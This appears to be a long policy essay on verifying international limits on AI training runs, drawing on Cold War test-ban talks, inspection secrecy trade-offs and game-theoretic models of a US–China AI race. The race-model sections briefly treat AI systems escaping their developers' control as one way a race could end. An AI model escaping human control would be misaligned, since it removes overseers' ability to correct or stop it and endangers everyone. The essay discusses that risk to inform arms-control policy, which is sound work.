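The proposal closest to the CTBT's verification system comes from a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, starts with a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties nearly always inspect each other. From 1988, for instance, some thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the lorries leaving it. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international organisation in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for bilateral treaties. Such organisations also rely on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often.

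Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate. It would rely on a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect power grid data, semiconductor export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that operators volunteer. An anomaly in the data would lead to an on-site inspection. States could also request inspections, and inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities.

The cloud data might be the easiest part to organise. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a very capable model, and cloud companies check for that notice before renting out the chips. The board considers this technically feasible today. But the system doesn't cover a government that owns its chips, and a developer could rent chips in a country outside the system.

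The proposed network would resemble the CTBTO's network in Vienna but depend much more on cooperation. The CTBTO's stations detect waves and gases that no state can stop at its border. The governments and companies under suspicion would supply the export records, cloud data and voluntary readings, and often the power-grid figures too, so a state that wanted to hide a training run would control much of the evidence about it. Satellite images and intelligence could expose some false reports, but they would have to replace the physical evidence that a nuclear test produces.

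Andersson Sundén and colleagues see other limits to the comparison. The inspectorate would struggle to keep its staff, because arms-control inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn from $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspection procedures would also need constant revision, whereas those for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997.

The boldest feature of the design is its automatic trigger for inspections. An unusual enough pattern of computing would start an inspection without an accusation or the council vote that the CTBT requires. The trigger is automatic because states rarely demand an inspection of a country that a great power protects.

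This would make the network's false-alarm rate extremely important, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work. If the network monitored 10,000 data centres and its daily test wrongly flagged an innocent one only once in a thousand times, it would still trigger ten needless inspections a day, or 3,650 a year. By comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in total.

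## How much certainty is enough

Every method of checking a limit on training would miss some forbidden runs and cast suspicion on some innocent data centres. Engineers can reduce both kinds of error and estimate how often each will happen, but governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. The attempt to ban all nuclear tests, which ran from 1958 to 1963, failed largely because governments could not agree on this.

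### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). They did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide when a suspicious tremor warranted an on-site inspection.

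The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, after a final rush of tests, and began to negotiate. The moratorium lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists doubts about verification among the problems in the talks, alongside domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over public opinion.

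Seismometers registered many tremors that analysts could not identify as earthquakes or explosions, and a team inspecting the site might be able to tell which they were. American officials usually spoke of 20 visits a year, a figure that Burr and Montford trace to the idea of sampling 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about a hundred such tremors a year. The Soviet Union offered three visits in August 1960, according to a chronology in TIME, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

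In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting an American "offer" of two to four inspections, which Kennedy denied having made. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had talked informally and without an interpreter with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, and remembered mentioning eight to ten inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, records that Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower numbers. By February 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections and Moscow was offering two or three. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides agreed on how the inspections would work.

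Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, retells the episode in War on the Rocks as a warning to people designing AI treaties. He writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

Seismology could not have settled how many inspections were enough. Suppose that ten of the hundred unidentified tremors in a year were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which tremors to visit at random. Three visits would have a 27 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, seven visits 53 per cent, and twenty visits 90 per cent. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors and done better. But whether a one-in-four risk of exposure would have deterred the Soviet leadership depended on how Khrushchev judged that risk.

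The Harvard Crimson argued in early 1963 that the gap between the seven inspections Washington wanted and the three Moscow offered hardly mattered. It said Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed few inspections, and Moscow that a few inspectors would do it no harm. But both governments had other worries. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, says the Western powers feared that a weakly verified treaty would set a bad precedent for later ones. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." His suspicion of inspections had some basis, since Burr and Montford find that American officials, including Eisenhower, valued them partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

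In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out all inspections. The negotiators turned to what became the Limited Test Ban Treaty and agreed on a text within two weeks. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes the success to the narrower scope, because a treaty that left out underground tests needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. The U.S. Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

### Muffled explosions

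Opponents of a complete ban also argued that the Soviet Union could hide large underground explosions by decoupling them, as the United States accused China of doing in February 2026. When a device goes off packed tightly in rock, the blast crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If the device is decoupled by setting it off in a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. The pressure on them is then low enough for the rock to spring back instead of breaking, so a much weaker wave leaves the site.

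Setting off a nuclear device in a large underground cavity does muffle its seismic signal. In 1966 the United States detonated a device of about 380 tons in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the signal was roughly 70 times weaker than it would have been if the device had been tightly packed in the salt. But the volume of the cavity has to grow with the yield. A state that wanted to hide a test of several kilotons would have to dig an enormous chamber, dispose of the rock or brine without anyone noticing, and keep radioactive gas from escaping.

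No experiment of that kind existed during the talks, so both camps argued from assumptions. As Daley describes it, opponents of the ban assumed favourable geology and competent digging, and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and the consequences for a state caught trying. Both camps made technical claims, but the standard of certainty each wanted did not follow from the science.

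The opponents' motives make their technical argument against a complete ban hard to judge. Edward Teller, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, said that hidden underground tests made such a ban unworkable, but he also wanted testing to continue. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the same, and thought that only an energetic test programme could keep the United States ahead. In 1959 new American data seemed to show that the Geneva scientists had overstated how easy it was to tell tests from earthquakes. The data were misleading, according to Burr and Montford, but still deepened the disagreement.

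People who accepted the same evidence still disagreed about how reliable verification had to be. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect system that gave enough reason not to cheat, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. His comparison seems better, because an ironclad standard compares a treaty with perfect compliance, which was never an available option.

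### What inspectors learn by the way

Khrushchev's fear of showing weakness is an example of a more general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors would learn other things as well, such as where a base is vulnerable or how little ammunition is in store. This would help explain why rivals keep arming when they could often save a great deal by agreeing not to. The usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat in secret, but a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

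In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough that secret arming would not be worthwhile, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, the two states cannot make a deal, although both would be better off under one that both kept.

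Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice one that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves, which the cheater stands to lose. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the effort. Suppose G is five times S and k is negligible. If the effort has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need a 44 per cent chance of noticing it. At 15 per cent, they need 71 per cent.

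These numbers are invented, but they show why an activity that a state can finish quickly, such as a training run, needs close monitoring. The formula also assumes that everyone learns immediately when the effort succeeds. A government that secretly trained a model might not reveal it, in which case monitoring would have to be even better.

Surprisingly, the two states in the model can fail to reach a deal only if inspections reveal information of military use. Without that side information, they could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could add monitoring until it was good enough.

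Iraq before the 2003 war is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, planning to revive them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office. That office guarded Saddam as well as concealing the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

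Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks had fallen. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards without permission.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of inspectors did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The cases show that this fear was a serious problem in several very different settings, but not how often some other disagreement would have prevented a deal anyway.

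### A data centre with three kinds of customer

Civilian uses make the problem worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how they complicate arms control, and Daley takes up its contrast between missiles and biological weapons. A missile silo is large and immobile, and it has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain many trade secrets. A large AI data centre is as easy to find as a silo, but the activity inside is as ambiguous as the contents of a fermenter.

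A company might have 20,000 H100 chips in one building, using 12,000 to answer customers' questions and renting 5,000 to universities for protein research and 3,000 to the defence ministry. Inspectors who want to rule out a forbidden training run may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. A rival could use the same information to learn how fast the country can mobilise computing in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are, which buildings serve the armed forces and how the company organises its most valuable work.

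The government might ask for the ministry's chips to be exempt. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a similar compromise. Coe and Vaynman point out that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. For AI, such an exemption is tolerable only if the training limit is high. At the speed assumed earlier, 3,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about ten days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴.

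Moving the ministry's chips to a separate building would help more. How much an inspection reveals depends on what other secrets are kept at the site, so inspectors could examine the commercial building thoroughly and use simpler checks on the military one, such as counting chips and limiting the speed of the cables between them. The move would cost money and identify a military target. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* notes that information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

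In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is less worried about disclosing locations. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two possible nuclear bans is also relevant to where inspectors should go. To enforce a ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium, they would inspect a few large, slow plants. To enforce a ban on turning the material into weapons, they would have to search many military bases for a small activity that a state could disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Chip factories resemble the plants that make the nuclear material, so counting chips as they leave the factory exposes far fewer secrets than finding out what each chip does afterwards.

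### Whether better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's main claim, published in August 2026, is that better monitoring can make an agreement less likely. The treaty Daley has in mind would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but it would not limit training.

Fear of spying and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. A government fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it shares less. The rival is then less sure that the government is complying. Better analysis, much of it done by AI, extracts more evidence of cheating from the data that is shared, but it also extracts more secrets, so the government assumes its rival will learn them and guards its data more closely. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country cite the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard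 requires more intrusive inspections, which revive the fear of spying.

There is good evidence that governments restrict access because of what visitors might learn, as Khrushchev, interwar Britain and Saddam all did. With AI, a government must also consider what future systems could infer from records that its rival has stored.

But a government can sometimes reveal less without leaving its rival much less certain. In the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, and later realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The treaty of 1987 relied on much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet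 Union could hide some violations from such a system but judged it good enough.

The claim about better analysis is the newest and least tested part of the argument. In the Cold War, better technology made agreement easier. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 and similar talks succeeded a few years later because good satellite surveillance had become available in the meantime. But satellites could photograph a missile field whether or not its owner had signed a treaty, so signing revealed nothing more. Daley, by contrast, is mostly concerned with data that a government agrees to provide.

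The satellite precedent therefore applies better to a high training limit, which suits remote sensing, than to one as low as MIRI's, which requires information from inside buildings to check. Daley does not measure whether better analysis improves detection faster than it exposes secrets, so this concern is reasonable but not yet established.

The 1963 record on domestic politics is mixed. Opponents of a test ban seized on every doubt, but Washington meanwhile reduced the number of inspections it demanded from 20 to seven. Coe and Vaynman think hawks can block treaties only because neither side will allow enough monitoring to satisfy them. In later work, Vaynman finds that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can also make agreements possible, including some with intensive verification.

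Governments that cannot meet a stricter standard can narrow the treaty to what they are able to check, as they did with the 1963 test ban, instead of seeking more access. For AI, that would probably mean raising the training limit until less intrusive methods were enough, but this would permit runs that drafters such as MIRI consider too dangerous.

### Answering only the treaty's question

Daley's first remedy is to separate the fact inspectors need to verify for a treaty from everything else they might find out. The inspected government should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. The sensor at the missile factory worked on the same principle.

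Protecting company secrets is harder when monitors ask the same question every day. A single report that a cluster stayed within its limit reveals almost nothing, but a year of daily reports on how busy it was could show when a company starts its experiments and how often its machines break down. Daley therefore wants engineers to test what a rival could learn by combining repeated answers with satellite images, job advertisements and other sources. One recent project measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

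A neutral inspectorate could also tell the rivals only whether each had complied. Coe and Vaynman say this would in principle eliminate the problem, but both sides have to trust the inspectorate to report cheating and to keep spies out, and spies infiltrated the United Nations inspectorate in Iraq. On this point the MIRI draft, which shares everything with the American and Chinese governments, looks weaker than the related draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the agency would disclose less.

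Cryptography might reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer would first commit to its training records by handing over hashes of them, the short fingerprints described earlier. It would then compute a proof that the operations in those records add up to less than the limit. The other side could check the proof by computer without learning the data, the methods or the model's size.

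The proof covers only the records, so inspectors would still need evidence that the records include all the work the chips did and that no other chips exist. As Daley says, such a proof can limit what it discloses, under stated assumptions, but it cannot establish how much remaining risk Washington or Beijing should accept.

Baker is fairly optimistic that, with preparation, such methods could reduce the secrecy problem to a level that states managed in nuclear arms control. The strongest systems for verifying limits on weapons, bans on testing and the peaceful use of nuclear material have no known major failures, though undetected violations would not appear in that record. All of them grew out of weaker systems, some of which failed. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections before 1991, and governments then greatly strengthened the rules.

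### Testing together before negotiating

Rivals can also develop and test the instruments jointly before they agree on a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It began work in Geneva in 1976, when no such treaty was in prospect. Its seismologists, who came from Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral countries, worked out how to pool readings from around the world and tested the method in three large exercises, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. In the first, countries mostly exchanged brief measurements of each signal. By the third, stations were sending recordings to a prototype of the present data centre. When the treaty opened for signature in 1996, a working model of much of its monitoring system already existed.

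Daley takes this as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, but notes that the work took two decades within an established arms-control system. AI changes too quickly to wait that long. Daley suggests short rounds of testing, at first perhaps unofficial or in each country separately, to measure what a device detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives warning. Independent teams would try to defeat the devices under conditions agreed beforehand. A panel that both sides trusted would publish the results, with their margins of error, but not the methods of evasion. Critics could still object, but they would have to address the measurements.

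The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was quicker and dealt with a single dispute, over how to measure whether an underground test stayed below the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The United States preferred to lower a cable into the ground close to the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The Soviet Union preferred seismometers, which need less access. In August Soviet scientists took measurements at an American explosion in Nevada, and in September Americans did the same at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The treaty's 1990 protocol included both methods.

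A similar experiment for AI could be small. Each country might run a training job of 10²² FLOP alongside other jobs. At the speed assumed earlier, the training would take 16 H100s about 18 days. Guests from the other country would try to find the training run and estimate its size with agreed instruments. The hosts could then ask what else the guests had learned.

Panda and McKeon, two specialists in nuclear weapons policy, recommend this kind of preparation even when a political opening seems unlikely. They also say in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) that people who write about AI tend to conflate two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Arms-control verification lets states judge whether their rivals are complying with an agreement, and its methods range from intrusive inspections of missile factories to remote monitoring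 with seismometers. An agency modelled on the IAEA might monitor companies' data centres, but that alone would not reassure Washington about a Chinese military project.

Panda and McKeon think most of the serious obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI. They urge governments not to plan around the worst case, to define terms carefully and to bring technical advisers together. They also propose an exchange between verification experts.

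The advice about worst cases is the hardest to apply here. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to Ronald Reagan, called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, verification can miss small breaches and still be effective. Coe and Vaynman argue similarly that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon would matter less. A training limit set well below the dangerous level has the same advantage, since a run slightly over it would do little harm. But nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and someone who believes that a single undetected run could be fatal will find hardly any verification system adequate.

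Time for this work may be short. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI and has interviewed arms-control negotiators, tells Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Harris instead expects a deadly AI accident to push the American and Chinese presidents into an emergency deal, and says the technology to verify Chinese compliance does not yet exist.

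## The objection that restraint gives rivals an advantage

Governments argue so hard about verification because each fears that a rival will press ahead while it holds back. That fear is the main objection to a test ban. In the United States it is nearly always about China, and the full argument runs like this:

1. A country that leads in advanced AI gains large and lasting power over the others.
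2. A rival would not stop, or would agree to stop and then cheat.
3. Nobody would catch the cheating in time.
4. A country that restrains itself therefore loses.

American officials repeatedly made parts of this case in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

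Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, accepted on 23 September that AI carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He spoke hours before President Xi Jinping was due in the United States. The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told Congress that America's lead was comfortable in 2020 but had begun to narrow significantly by 2024. A smaller lead makes the objection more pressing because it leaves less time to spare.

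Other critics doubt that treaties restrain anyone. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that five states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and that four more have acquired them since. It credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with keeping the number down. Four in over fifty years is arguably a good result, since President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. But nobody can cleanly separate the treaty's effect from that of American protection.

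Even Amodei accepts much of the objection. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thinks a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

"Unilateral disarmament" is a fair name for a pause by one country, because its rivals have promised nothing and could continue without breaking any agreement. The Free Beacon also criticises one such measure, a bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States.

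A treaty restrains both sides, and either can resume training if the other breaks it. MIRI's draft requires the United States and China to join from the start, so neither would hold back alone unless the other cheated or left. The objection then depends on how likely it is that a party could cheat without being detected in time.

People often fail to distinguish a pause that China joins from one that it does not. In a second essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this to mean a pause by American companies that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part. Amodei also opposes a pause for reasons unrelated to China, including the benefits of AI and his belief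 that companies can build it safely.

Free Beacon also argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while hackers are attacking the country. It says Chinese hackers have already used an open model against Taiwanese government websites. This is an argument against a one-sided halt, but under a training limit that covered both countries, defenders would keep their existing models, and neither they nor the attackers could legally train stronger ones.

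American companies face the same problem with each other. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both slowed down. Neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

### A game with two countries

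A simple game shows how much detection a treaty would need. Two countries each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, and the table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice.

| Its choice | If the other restrains itself | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Without inspectors, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other country holds back, racing yields a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the other country races, it yields 1 instead of 0. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

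Now suppose they sign a treaty with inspections. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country goes back to racing and the cheat gets only 1. If they don't, the cheat gets 4. With a chance *q* of detection in time, cheating pays only if

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 > 3,

which means that *q* must be below 1/3. If racing alone is worth *A* instead of 4, cheating pays only when

q < (A − 3) ÷ (A − 1).

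| Value of racing alone | Detection needed to make cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 98% |

Racing alone might be worth only 2 because the winner could lose control of its own system. Neither country would then gain by cheating if the other held back, but each would still do better to race if it expected the other to race. With these numbers, a country should restrain itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections would help by reassuring both sides.

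The dispute is therefore largely about how valuable winning the race would be and how dangerous. Suppose a safe win is worth 10, the winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and losing control is worth minus 20. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5, and inspectors need a 56 per cent chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating. If losing control is worth minus 40, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from joint restraint. Two officials who agreed about China and the inspectors could still disagree about the treaty because they disagreed about how bad losing control would be.

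For AI, it matters a great deal whether cheating is detected in time, because a state caught after a secret training run still has the model. If the model gives that state a payoff of 3 or more even after detection, cheating is never worse than keeping the treaty, however high the detection rate. Penalties could reduce what a state keeps when it is caught late, but a treaty that relies on catching violations afterwards is much weaker than it appears from the percentages in the table.

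The training limit and hidden chips mainly determine how close inspectors could come to these percentages. Amodei has suggested the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Sinha objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. A limit on the size of training runs would at least apply to something inspectors can count.

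### What happens when one country is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries, a leader and a laggard. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W, between 0 and 1, is the size of the winner's advantage. Uncontrolled superintelligence brings a loss of C, which may be greater than 1. A winner that raced avoids this catastrophe with probability 0.85, and a winner that observed a moratorium always avoids it.

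Take a laggard that would certainly lose if both countries paused and certainly win if it raced while the leader paused. Pausing is worth 1 − W to the laggard, and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × C, so it does better to pause when

C > (W − 0.15) ÷ 0.15.

If winning means everything (W = 1), the laggard pauses only if it thinks the harm from a loss of control would exceed about 5.7 times the value of winning. If W is a half, the threshold falls to about 2.3. If W is below 0.15, the laggard prefers to pause even if a catastrophe would merely wipe out its winnings. The leader's choice is much easier, because it gets 1 if both pause, since it stays ahead and runs no risk, and less than 1 if it races.

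Sinha describes four outcomes in a model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that has the same elements. Both countries may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake it. Sinha reads Amodei's first essay as a response to that sprint, because it proposes to hold China back with export controls. In the model, however, the laggard gives up the sprint when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and reducing its supply of chips does not increase that fear. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins amounts to setting W at 1, the value least favourable to an agreement.

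Fear of a catastrophe can also make a country race harder, if it thinks its rival is more careless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the saviour's trap. It gives the advantage of leading a race over following in one as

πself × V − I + D × (πself − πrival).

Here V is the value of the prize, I the cost of building the system and D the damage if it escapes control. The two πs are the country's estimates of the chances that its own system and its rival's would stay under control. Suppose D is 40 and a country thinks its own system is ten percentage points more likely than its rival's to stay under control. That belief alone adds 4 to the advantage of building the system first, and the rival may believe the same about itself.

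Amodei's worry about authoritarian states follows this reasoning. But the formula compares two positions in a race, and a treaty that stopped both countries would prevent the damage from either system. A greater danger therefore gives a country more reason to stop jointly with its rival, but less reason to stop alone.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead depend on how it is measured. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

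Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. Even a small difference in score can take months to close. DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were both released in December 2025, and DeepSeek's model scored 5 per cent lower on Epoch AI's index. It also scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, although the margins of error overlap.

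The gap may have narrowed since then. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese companies make some of the strongest open models, and the bank JPMorgan, as quoted by Global Times, places two from the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, close to the American frontier. But American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead.

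Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but a seven-month American lead is too short to allow that much delay if Chinese companies continue at full speed. If American companies stopped for a year, China would be about five months ahead by the end. If they worked at half speed, China would draw level after 14 months.

But China's pace depends partly on American work. Chinese companies can train on the output of American models (known as distillation), buy older training data at a discount, and skip experiments that others have already shown to fail. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist sheltering behind the leader. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should give the American companies a lead of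 about 13 months, but the institute thinks distillation cuts it by about half.

If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. A limit on American compute would reduce the lead more, but by less than it might seem. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if each is worth about the same, halving American compute would take away a little over three of the 13 months. ChinaTalk concludes that such measures would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

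Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which amounts to a lead of one to two years, and considers the burden of safety rules too small to matter much by comparison.

However, the evidence on how much China borrows from American models is weak. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, also suggests that the United States could slow the whole field by itself, but describes this as speculation and calls for measurements of how much each foreign model depends on American ones. That dependence may also be shrinking. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims that new safeguards have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the safeguards held, Chinese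 companies would fall further behind, but a slowdown in American development would have less effect on them.

These arguments apply to a moderate slowdown, but not to an American test ban that China had not joined. Critics are right that a strict one-sided halt would probably give rivals an advantage. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Qwen3-Max, which it released in September 2025. That is 15 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. If only American companies kept to that ceiling, they could train no new models of that size, while Chinese companies could go on building larger ones.

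### Whether a lead would last

The objection also depends on the lead bringing lasting power. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview with Schneider, Amodei compares very powerful AI to a new country of ten million people, each as able as a Nobel laureate in any field. Such AI would speed up science and the economy, and could help with intelligence work and with controlling swarms of drones. A state that had it would be much stronger than rivals that did not.

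In the same interview, Amodei estimates that the cost of building a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, which suggests that the advantage would be short. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $6 million two years later, and many more developers could afford it. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, even though producing plutonium is much harder than copying a model's weights.

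AI systems that speed up AI research might change this. Suppose research doubles in pace once systems reach a certain level, and the leader gets there seven months before its rival. In those seven months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 14, so the gap in capability doubles. But the rival's research also speeds up when its systems reach that level, and the rival is still only seven months behind.

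The leader would therefore have to use its seven months to stop the others. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that a racer can win only if it stops its rivals, who would otherwise build the same thing. It lists three other ways for a race to end: the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time, or the AI systems escape everyone's control.

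Officials who talk about staying ahead seldom say how they would stop China from catching up. A permanent lead would require something close to an attack on another nuclear power's AI industry, or an AI that could disable that industry without a war. If neither is realistic, the prize in the two-country game is worth much less than 10. It could still be worth a lot, since a few months of military superiority might settle a crisis.

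### Whether racing makes a country safer

A race can also undermine the security that it is supposed to provide. Lawfare argues that if winning means unassailable military dominance, as the racers themselves say, coming second could mean annihilation in a war, and no country can be sure of winning. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that America's efforts to hold China back could set off a conflict between them and wreck progress towards shared safety rules.

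A rival government that saw the United States coming close to permanent dominance would also have strong reasons to act while it still could. It might hack the project, bribe or threaten its staff, damage the power supply or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed treating this danger as a deterrent. They argued that no state would bid for dominance if it expected its rivals to wreck the attempt. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

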